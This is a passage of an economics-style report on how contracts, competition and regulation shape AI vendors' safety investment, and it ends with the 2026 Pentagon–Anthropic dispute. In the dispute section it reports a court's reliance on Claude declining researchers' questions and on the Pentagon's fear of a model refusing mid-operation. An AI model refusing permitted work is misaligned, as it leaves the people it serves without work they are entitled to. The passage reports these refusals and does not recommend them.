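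Even with a bonus, the winning vendor may not have done the safety work. Suppose there are very many bidders, and the work is worth 12 to the hospital group, costs a vendor 8, and brings the vendor almost no benefit apart from the bonus. Bu and colleagues' formula implies that the best bonus is about 12, but that the winner has done the work only a third of the time. The group gains less than 0.8 on average by offering the bonus. If the work were worth 80 to the group, the winner would have done it 90% of the time.

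The result holds for both first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and second-price auctions, in which it pays the second-highest bid. But it assumes that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, that all bidders use the same strategy, and that the reward rises in proportion to quality. With few bidders, the best reward can be smaller than the full benefit. A reward equal to the full benefit has no effect if that benefit is too small to justify the investment even for a bidder that is sure to win.

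With AI vendors, the hardest condition to meet is that the buyer can measure quality after the sale and must pay a reward based on it. Like damages for poor quality, such a reward does little to prevent rare disasters. Competition lets the buyer recover much of the reward through lower bids, but it doesn't make the safety work any easier to prove.

### Competition and informal promises

With the free rival worth 10 available, the hospital group would still just accept an enforceable contract at 12, but it would not keep an informal promise to pay that price every year. If it breaks the promise, it saves 2 now and can use the rival's system next year. It keeps 10 a year either way, so it loses nothing in later years. A rival worth 8 also makes the promise harder to keep, because it halves the yearly loss from breaking it from 4 to 2 and raises the required discount factor from 1/3 to 1/2.

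Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020) found in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* that competition damages informal agreements in practice. Rwandan farmers sell coffee cherries to mills, which may lend them money or supply fertiliser and other inputs before the harvest. Some farmers accept part of their payment months later, which helps them save. Neither side can rely on courts if a farmer takes a loan and then sells to another mill, or if a mill fails to make the later payment.

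The researchers surveyed nearly all of the 214 mills operating in 2012, along with farmers near each one, and combined their answers into an index of informal cooperation. Mills might choose places where cooperation is already weak or strong, so comparing areas with many mills to areas with few could have misled the researchers. Instead, they used an engineering model, never put into practice, that identified good sites for mills. They compared mills with equally suitable surroundings but different numbers of good sites 5 to 10 kilometres away.

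An additional competing coffee mill within 10 kilometres lowered the cooperation index by 0.28 standard deviations. Farmers sold less coffee to mills and processed more of it at home, which earned them about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries instead of the 200 that mills paid. The additional mill did not raise the prices farmers received, and it reduced their revenue by about 8%. A mill already had six competitors on average, so the estimate measures the effect of adding a seventh and is weak evidence about the effect of breaking up a monopoly.

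The mills are buyers, so this evidence is about competition among buyers rather than suppliers. Competition weakens cooperation partly by tempting farmers to sell elsewhere, as an AI vendor might take a hospital group's advance payment and then give its best engineers to a bank. But cooperation was also weaker when a mill faced competitors too far away for the farmer to sell to. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to competition reducing the mill's profits, and with them the value of future business. Competition among AI suppliers could weaken their promises in the same way, because a vendor that earns little from a customer loses little by disappointing it.

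In laboratory markets, it matters whether there are more buyers or more sellers. In Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), *Competition and Relational Contracts*, students traded for 15 rounds. A buyer offered a fixed price and asked for a certain quality, and the seller who accepted could then deliver any quality. Some markets had ten buyers and seven sellers, and others had seven buyers and ten sellers. Traders could recognise one another and so build relationships.

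Long-term relationships formed in both kinds of market but were less common when buyers outnumbered sellers. Buyers were just as likely to offer a good seller another deal, but the seller more often left for another buyer. Even so, average quality was almost identical in the two markets. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the higher prices that competing buyers paid, which led sellers to deliver better quality even outside long-term relationships.

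In these markets the buyer paid a price fixed in advance, so only the seller could cheat. A surplus of sellers gave each one a reason to keep its customer. In the hospital example, the group promises a premium that it can refuse to pay once the vendor has done the work, and a surplus of vendors makes it easier for the group to cheat. If the group paid the premium before the work began, competition would help hold the vendor to its promise, but only if the group could see whether the vendor had kept it. The participants were students, as in the bargaining experiments, and may be a poor guide to how companies behave.

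### One supplier, two suppliers or payments to losers

When two vendors might both do the safety work or both skip it, the buyer can help by choosing one. Suppose the hospital group announces that it will buy from vendor A if A's system is safe and costs no more than 12. Vendor B then has no reason to do the work, and A can do it without fear of a price war. The table compares this with other approaches when the clinics are not buying and a free unsafe system is available. Joint value is the combined value to the group and the vendors after paying for the safety work.

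| Approach | Average safety spending | Chance that the group gets a safe system | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the free unsafe system | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Let two vendors guess what the other will do | 5.3 | 56% | 11.3 |
| Commit to one vendor | 8 | 100% | 14 |
| Have two vendors do the work | 16 | 100% | 6 |

Committing to one vendor produces the most value here, but it brings back the hold-up problem. After A has spent its 8, the group can threaten to use the free system unless A cuts its price, so the group needs to be bound to pay. A promise to buy only from A would shift the risk to the group, since A could then charge up to 22. The commitment should therefore set the price, or at least a maximum.

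In *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) compare the expense of equipping a second supplier with the loss from bargaining with only one. In their model, a supplier has to buy equipment before it can serve the buyer. Competition between two independent, equipped suppliers leads to an efficient deal, whereas haggling with only one destroys part of the gain. Having two suppliers is therefore better only when the equipment is cheap enough. A single supplier should be independent if the equipment is also valuable elsewhere; otherwise, the buyer should own the equipment and employ the supplier.

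For an independent supplier, they recommend a "master supply agreement", which may do little more than state that the buyer intends to purchase. Even this can encourage the supplier to invest, because it makes a competing investment less likely. They also find that the buyer can gain by subsidising two suppliers. If haggling with one vendor would destroy a quarter of the safe system's value, or 5.5, a second vendor would be worth having if its safety work cost 5, but not if it cost 8.

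Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a contract can specify the investment. A hospital group could write a contract to subsidise a second vendor's computers, but it would have more trouble writing one for careful testing.

A second supplier also protects the buyer if the first supplier's safety work fails. Suppose each vendor's safety work has an independent 50% chance of success, and a success adds 40 to the system's value. The first vendor's work adds 20 on average. The second vendor's work adds 10 on average, because it adds value only if the first vendor fails and the second succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. That is more than its cost of 8. If a success added only 12, the second vendor's work would add 3 on average, less than its cost.

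The group could get two vendors to do the work without reimbursing them by promising a prize to whichever has the safer system, choosing at random if they are equally safe. A court would need to verify only that the group paid one of them, so the group would gain nothing by lying about the quality. If the work always succeeds, a prize just above 16 is enough, because each vendor has an even chance of winning if both do the work and gets nothing if it alone skips it.

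Paying the loser can reduce the risk of competing, but only if the group can withhold the payment from a loser that skipped the work. With 4 for the loser, the prize could fall to 12 and each vendor would still recover its 8 on average. If the group cannot prove the omission in court, however, a vendor can do nothing, lose and collect 4, while a vendor that does the work only breaks even. The prize would then have to rise to 20 to keep both vendors working, and the group would pay 24 in total for a system worth 22.

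## Models of safety investment in AI markets

Most of the results so far come from models of ordinary goods, but a few recent papers model AI markets directly. Some study a developer that sells to other companies, which is close to procurement, and others study developers racing each other to build more advanced systems. The papers reach different conclusions about whether competition helps safety, partly because they model different competitors.

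### One provider and many clients

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* has one provider of a language model and several client firms that compete with one another. In the paper's example, the clients are travel agencies that want a chatbot to handle customers. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Events happen in this order:

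1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. The provider bargains separately with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and demand determines their prices.

In the second stage, the provider and an agency settle on the fee that maximises

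(agency's gain from the deal)^(1 − φ) × (provider's gain from the deal)^φ

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Each side's gain is its profit with the deal minus its profit if this one agency loses access to the model. An agency without access goes back to its old, more expensive way of working while its rivals keep their chatbots. The provider loses that agency's fee but keeps everyone else's. If agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider ends up with a share φ of what each agency gains from access, after covering the cost of running the model. In the terms used earlier, losing access is a disagreement payoff, and the two sides split the difference.

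The provider bargains after paying for its safety training, so it faces the same hold-up problem as the hospital group's vendor. As in that example, fees from a second client can make the training worthwhile.

### Who invests too little and who invests more

A provider that can choose how much to spend on safety tends to spend too little, even with many clients, because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of each client's gain. If bargaining power is equal, fees are flat, and the value of the provider's safety data to its clients grows with the square root of the amount, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. This result holds as long as the clients are still adding their own training.

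Charging by usage further weakens the provider's incentive to invest in safety. A fee for each piece of text the model processes raises an agency's cost of serving one more customer, so the agency loses business to its rivals and the provider can capture less of the gain from a safer model. A buyer that wants its supplier to invest in safety therefore has some reason to prefer a flat fee.

The agencies have the opposite tendency. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those captured sales benefit the agency but not the industry as a whole. If there are five agencies with moderately similar products, and doubling the safety data halves the accidents, each chatbot gets about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit.

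For society, however, the agencies in this example spend slightly too little. When Tsoy also counts what customers gain from lower prices and higher sales, the best amount is 58% above the level that maximises industry profit. Agencies exceed that amount only if enough of them sell similar enough products. More rivals also reduce each agency's profits, which gives it less reason to invest.

If the provider does too little, the chatbots are still as safe as long as the agencies are adding training of their own, because they make up the shortfall exactly. This is wasteful because several agencies each pay to fix a failure that the provider could have fixed once for all of them. The agencies would pay the provider more to do it, but they bargain separately and only after the provider has invested.

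This conclusion depends on clients being able to do the work themselves. A travel agency might be able to train a chatbot on its own cancellation rules, but a hospital group that buys access to a leading model usually cannot repair the model's basic safety training, so a shortfall is more likely to reach patients. Tsoy also assumes that clients can see how much safety training the provider has done. Otherwise, the fee would not rise with the amount of training.

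### Adding more providers

Tsoy's main model has competing buyers and a single supplier, whereas the hospital group is one buyer that may have several suppliers to choose from. An appendix sketches how to add more suppliers. Suppliers are first matched with buyers, at random in the simplest version. While negotiating the fee, a buyer can threaten to switch to another supplier, which would accept a fee that just covers the cost of running its model. Switching has to be costly, for instance because the buyer has built its software around one model. Otherwise, suppliers undercut each other until they earn nothing from serving buyers and leave the market.

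In this version, adding suppliers reduces fees but not safety investment, because the threat to switch lowers the fee by the same amount with or without the safety training. Competition did increase the reward for safety in the earlier example of a free rival system, but that example used the deal-me-out rule, which the appendix does not consider. Because the appendix matches suppliers with clients at random, it also leaves out the most obvious way competition could help, which is by letting safer suppliers win more clients.

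Lower fees can still drive a provider out of the market. If a new company could enter and promise the same safety training, the existing provider would make a profit only by spreading the cost of training over many clients. With equal bargaining power and flat fees, it would need at least three. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push fees down by giving clients an alternative. A client that switched to one would generally get a less safe product, because it would lose the benefit of the provider's training.

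### When a safety rule makes the product less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak standard can do harm. Its simplest model has one developer of a general-purpose system and one specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. The developer then chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

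The table uses the numbers from the paper's own example and assumes that the companies share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

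Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and earn half as much. If a rule requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it already reaches, the developer can do nothing and the specialist will bring the product to 0.49 alone, because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer loses very little revenue and saves its entire safety budget.

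With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the worst of them cut safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist backfires. They also solved 49,686 numerical games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Rules also backfired in those games when they fell mainly on the specialist and required slightly less safety than the companies would have reached anyway.

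Rules for both companies can make everyone better off, as the last row shows. Each company normally does too little because it pays for its own work but gets only half of the revenue. Both would gain by promising to do more, but once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better to break its promise. The regulator makes the promises credible. A contract could do the same if a court could measure safety as reliably as the regulator does in this model, but in the hospital example it can't.

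Tsoy attributes the different result to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to matter most. First, Tsoy's travel agencies already make up for any shortfall in the provider's work, so a minimum below their usual level changes nothing. Second, the provider negotiates its fee after investing and is paid less if it leaves the agencies more work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has a fixed share of revenue, which doesn't fall when it leaves work to the specialist.

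### Racing to be first

Developers also compete to build more capable systems first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe.

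If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In this race, the first firm to build AGI gets the reward, whereas a hospital group choosing among vendors may pay more for a safer system.

When enough firms compete, they keep racing to build AGI even if each expects to lose from it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Suppose AGI has an even chance of ending in catastrophe. If it does, every firm loses 8, and if it doesn't, the winner gains 10. A single firm expects to gain 1. Two equally matched firms each expect to lose 1.5 and would prefer that neither raced. But a firm that drops out while the other continues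 expects to lose 4, so both keep racing.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the number of firms determines whether it also makes the race safer. It does if there are few enough firms that AGI is still worth having for each of them, but with more firms than that, it makes the race more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry and improve it in a crowded one.

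Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a higher price for computing power can either improve or reduce safety. When developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only if more capable systems are sufficiently harder to make safe. A subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided it is large enough that nobody else can keep up, but a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely.

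Other models qualify the claim that more competitors are worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through a dangerous activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Comparing this result with that of the AGI model, which Polborn co-wrote, shows how much depends on the details of the race.

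Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead to too much caution as well as too little. In their model, two developers decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, and a developer pays for only part of any harm it causes. If testing is reliable, waiting raises their joint profits, but both may release early for fear of losing customers. If testing is unreliable and their systems are similar, each may instead wait to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe.

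Safety also depends on how quickly developers can observe each other's decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each permanently stop developing. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If the delay is long enough, they may keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stopped would gain little while its unaware rival kept developing.

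Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan adjusted the model to fit a published scenario's assumptions that this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. These results depend on the scenario's assumptions.

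### From AI markets to a procurement contract

The table compares the models that bear most closely on a contract with the hospital example.

| Model | Who competes | Who pays for harm | What the parties bargain over | Enforcement of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Client firms | Client firms | The fee, after the provider invests | None, or a regulator that enforces perfectly |
| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody | Neither company directly, but safer products earn more | Shares of revenue, before anyone invests | None, or a regulator that enforces perfectly |
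| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers | Every firm | Nothing | Depends on credible commitments and public policy |
| Choi and colleagues | Two developers | Partly the developer, partly society | Nothing | Liability for part of the harm |
| Hospital example | Buyers, vendors or both | Mainly the hospital group | The price, before or after the vendor invests | A court, up to D |

Tsoy's explanation of why the provider invests too little in safety applies most directly. Tsoy shows that hold-up can arise in a model of a market like the one for language models, and that serving many clients reduces it. Tsoy does not consider an outside-option contract, which would change the order of events because the client would promise a premium before the provider started its safety training. The model also gives little guidance on how large D needs to be, since its regulator can always impose a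 big enough fine.

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and safety stays the same. Tsoy assumes that the two sides also bargain over the client's own safety work. A hospital group that cannot check what its vendor has done should not expect the same result.

The warning from Laufer and colleagues applies when a vendor gets a fixed share of its client's revenue. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on a vendor's model and pays the vendor 30% of sales. If a hospital group's contract requires only the chatbot company to meet a minimum safety standard, the vendor may leave more of the safety work to that company. The hospital group could require both to meet a standard, but only if it can check the vendor's part separately.

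The race models describe a pressure that the hospital example leaves out. Suppose the safety work costs the vendor 8 as before, but also takes its best researchers away from its next model and reduces its expected winnings from the race by 3. The work then costs the vendor 11. The premium in the outside-option contract has to rise from 2 to 5, and so does the minimum D. The hospital group would also struggle to tell whether a vendor claiming to lose 3 was exaggerating.

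A procurement contract can compensate one vendor for that delay, but it can do little to slow the race itself. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. The hospital group also has no reason to pay for the protection that a slower race would give everyone else.

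## Government buyers and AI safety terms

A government can pressure a vendor in ways that a hospital group cannot, because it writes some of the rules that vendors sell under and can order its other contractors to stop using a vendor's products. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, used both powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

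### From a memo to the courts

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, reports that the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic, in July 2025. Anthropic did not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Fortune (2026) reported that the company set these limits in its contract terms and built safeguards into the models.

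On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo that conflicted with those limits. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department reasoned that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

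Anthropic refused, and its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using it in them would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from records the government can legally buy. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and said that the two exceptions had not held up its use of Claude so far. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

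The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still defending the designation in November. He said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, so weapons makers in the Pentagon's supply chain could not use Claude for the work the Pentagon needed. The restrictions he described are broader than Amodei's two exceptions.

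OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the designation. The terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow "all lawful purposes" but refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and supplies the model only through the cloud. On 2 March, after a public backlash, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, sees the main difference as who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted to enforce them itself, whereas OpenAI's contract lets the government decide what the law allows.

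The Pentagon had relied on two laws for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain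 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals and that the government went on using Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not ruled on the request and the exclusion remained in force.

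### Who could afford to walk away

Anthropic's civilian business made it easier to refuse. Its two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The refusal also won it some customers. Tillipman reports that a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. But Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though the company has an interest in a high estimate.

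In the hospital example, the clinics' offers protect the vendor because the hospital group can do little to lower them except hide the test results. A government can do much more to lower other buyers' offers. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered Claude only where customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to report and stop such use, and that it is unclear how far this applies to their ordinary office work. A cautious contractor may therefore drop Claude altogether.

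Suppose the hospital group could halve the clinics' offers by refusing to work with any clinic that used the vendor's system. The offers would fall from 4 and 10 to 2 and 5, so the safety work would raise them by only 3. The premium needed to cover the work's cost of 8, which is also the amount a court has to enforce, would rise from 2 to 5. The offer for the safe system would also fall below the 10 that triggers the premium. An outside-option contract with a government would therefore need a clause that keeps the premium payable if the government restricts the vendor's other sales.

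The Pentagon also had alternatives. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. To make switching easier, the January memo required modular systems whose parts the Pentagon could replace quickly without the original contractor's help. A vendor that insists on restrictions may also have to compete with one that accepts the government's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he expected at least one rival to do whatever the government wanted.

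Replacing Claude immediately was harder, and the military used it in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The Pentagon's outside option was a rival's model, but installing it would take time, so the Pentagon's disagreement payoff depended on what it could use in the meantime. Anthropic kept that payoff high by offering to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Amodei wanted to avoid depriving soldiers of tools during combat, but the offer also gave up some of the company's leverage. Anthropic may have had little leverage to lose, since the Washington Post reported that the administration would use its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

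Anthropic and the Pentagon could each accuse the other of hold-up. Anthropic had built custom models for national security customers before the Pentagon demanded new terms. The Pentagon had come to depend on Claude and worried that Anthropic could refuse to serve it at a critical moment.

### Terms a government can escape

Signed restrictions may not bind a government for long. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, the government can cancel for its own convenience or order changes, and a vendor that objects usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic had an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules and gives the vendor only the contractual remedies it negotiated.

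OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but termination would not undo any surveillance that had already happened. OpenAI's safety filters could offer better protection because they can block a request immediately. It is unclear whether the filters or the "lawful purposes" clause would prevail if the two conflicted.

The same weakness would threaten a safety premium. If the government can cancel after the vendor has spent 8 on the work, the vendor cannot count on receiving the extra 2 unless the contract makes it payable on cancellation.

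The dispute is still poor evidence about how to reward upfront safety investment. The two sides argued over how the military could use Claude, not over who should pay for training or testing. The Pentagon also wanted fewer restrictions, and a buyer that would pay to have a safeguard removed will not agree to a premium for keeping it. The hospital group, by contrast, values the safety work at 12.

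The limit on surveillance mainly protects people who are not parties to the contract, so it concerns harm to outsiders more than hold-up. The limit on autonomous weapons is closer to the hospital example, because Amodei's objection was partly that the product was not good enough. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

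The dispute could still discourage other vendors from investing in safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. If a vendor sees a 10% chance that a safeguard will lose it 30 in sales, it has to add an expected loss of 3 to the safeguard's cost.

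### Requiring safety instead of paying for it

A government that wants safety work can make it a condition of eligibility and refuse to buy from vendors that have not done it. The vendor pays for the work and gets only permission to sell to that government in return.

The table shows what such a condition would do in the hospital example if the vendor can serve only one customer. A vendor that skips the work can sell only to the clinics, if they are buying.

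| Other buyers and bargaining | Vendor's profit if it skips the work | Vendor's profit if it does the work | Does the vendor do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other buyers, even split | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| No other buyers, buyer names the price | 0 | −8 | No |
| Clinics are buying, deal-me-out with equal shares | 4 | 3 | No |
| Clinics are buying, buyer names the price | 4 | 2 | No |

In the first case, a vendor could earn 5 by skipping the safety work without the condition. The condition rules that out, so the vendor accepts a profit of 3, and the hospital group gets a safe system without paying a premium. But when the clinics are buying, the vendor sells them an unsafe system instead, and the hospital group gets nothing.

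Eligibility conditions therefore work best on vendors that depend on the government, and outside-option contracts on vendors with other customers. A government can also combine the two approaches. In the last case, the vendor would meet the condition for a premium of just over 2.

If safety work is a condition of purchase, the buyer can judge the work before buying and doesn't have to prove anything in court. But the buyer has to be willing to go without the system. If a vendor offers an unsafe system worth 10 to the buyer for a price of 5, the buyer gains by making an exception, and a vendor that expects this will skip the safety work. The January memo made exceptions easier. It listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute.

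A softer approach is to score bids higher when the vendor has done the safety work. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that this can be more effective at first than a minimum requirement, because it changes vendors' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. If a contract is worth 20 to the winner before safety costs, safety work costing 8 pays for itself only if it raises the chance of winning by at least 40 percentage points. Once every bidder has done the work, it gives none of them an advantage, but a bidder that stopped would score lower than the others.

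### The executive order and federal purchasing rules

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary process for testing the most advanced models. According to Tillipman, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order explicitly rules out using the process for mandatory licensing.

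Tillipman expects government purchasing to make the testing process nearly compulsory anyway, because agencies can give credit for taking part and most lack the expertise to test a leading model themselves. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and later became law. If AI testing follows the same path, developers will take part to protect their future sales, even without payment for the safety work itself.

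Such a requirement can also raise a vendor's outside option, which is what it could earn by selling to other buyers. A law known as Section 508 required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that they complied, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. If clinics similarly came to trust a federal safety review, they could recognise a safer system and would pay more for it.

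The new process is badly suited to that role. Its benchmark is classified, and the "covered" label means a model is capable enough to need special handling, not that it is safe. A developer could earn credit for taking part without showing that its safety work was any good.

Other federal rules set conditions on AI vendors, but not necessarily for safety. The Department of Energy treats compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" as material to a vendor's eligibility for contracts and payment, and its clause also covers subcontractors at every level. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. A presidential memorandum on national security directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that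 show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

The Pentagon's January memo also rewards speed by making delivery of the latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for future purchases. That leaves vendors little time for specific safety tests they can run only on the finished model, such as checking it against the military's own procedures.

These rules can still give a vendor a strong reason to keep its promises. Prime contractors certify that they meet the terms of their contracts, and a materially false certification can expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, a federal anti-fraud law. This can raise D, but it helps only with promises that someone can check.

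### Why AI companies accept or avoid defence work

Whether safety conditions drive vendors away depends on how much they want the government's business. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) invited 370 American AI firms whose products might have military uses to take a survey about selling to the Pentagon, and 111 completed it. The respondents all knew how their firms made business decisions, and most were senior executives. Bowne then interviewed 15 of them, chosen to cover a range of firm sizes, funding and experience with the Pentagon.

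About 79% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer. But 88% agreed at least somewhat that competing for its contracts was slower and harder than competing for commercial ones, and 79% agreed at least somewhat that its contracts cost more to carry out. If the terms and process were the same, 54% would find the military at least somewhat more attractive than a commercial buyer, and 14% disagreed.

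Ethical objections seemed to matter less than these costs. About 65% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the military using their products for lethal purposes, and 11% were uncomfortable. No interviewee called military use an absolute reason to refuse a contract, although several from start-ups said their firms would not supply technology for lethal use. The most common topic in the interviews was how to protect intellectual property.

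A separate safety review for each agency would add more to the cost of bidding than a single review that every agency accepted, and could discourage companies with plenty of commercial customers from bidding.

Several interviewees said a Pentagon contract also helped them sell to other customers. An executive at a large software company described the Pentagon's approval as a credential for security and trust. The head of a start-up said even a contract with very low profit margins could be valuable as marketing. A vendor may therefore accept a low price from a government because the sale improves its prospects with other buyers.

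Under an outside-option contract, if the clinics raise their offer from 4 to 10 because the vendor now supplies the military, the government could owe a safety premium to a vendor that has done no safety work. To avoid this, the contract would have to use offers made before the government's purchase became known.

Bowne could not draw a random sample, so the survey results describe the firms that took part and not the whole industry. Bowne also worked for the Defense Department and told participants so, which may have attracted firms that already liked the Pentagon or made participants less willing to criticise it. The dissertation dates from February 2023, three years before the dispute with Anthropic, and some of the same firms might now be more wary of a customer that can declare them a security risk.

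### Public money for work before delivery

None of the Pentagon agreements described here is known to tie its price to the vendor's outside option or to pay specifically for safety work before delivery. Most of their text is unpublished, so such terms could exist. OpenAI has said its safety researchers will help with the Pentagon's deployment, but its announcement includes no prices.

Prototype agreements are one way to pay for safety work early. One of Bowne's interviewees suggested that the Pentagon give several companies small, short contracts to build pilot versions, then choose the best one or two. A government could add safety testing to such contracts and pay for it even if the vendor lost the final competition. But a vendor that was unlikely to win would have little reason to test carefully.
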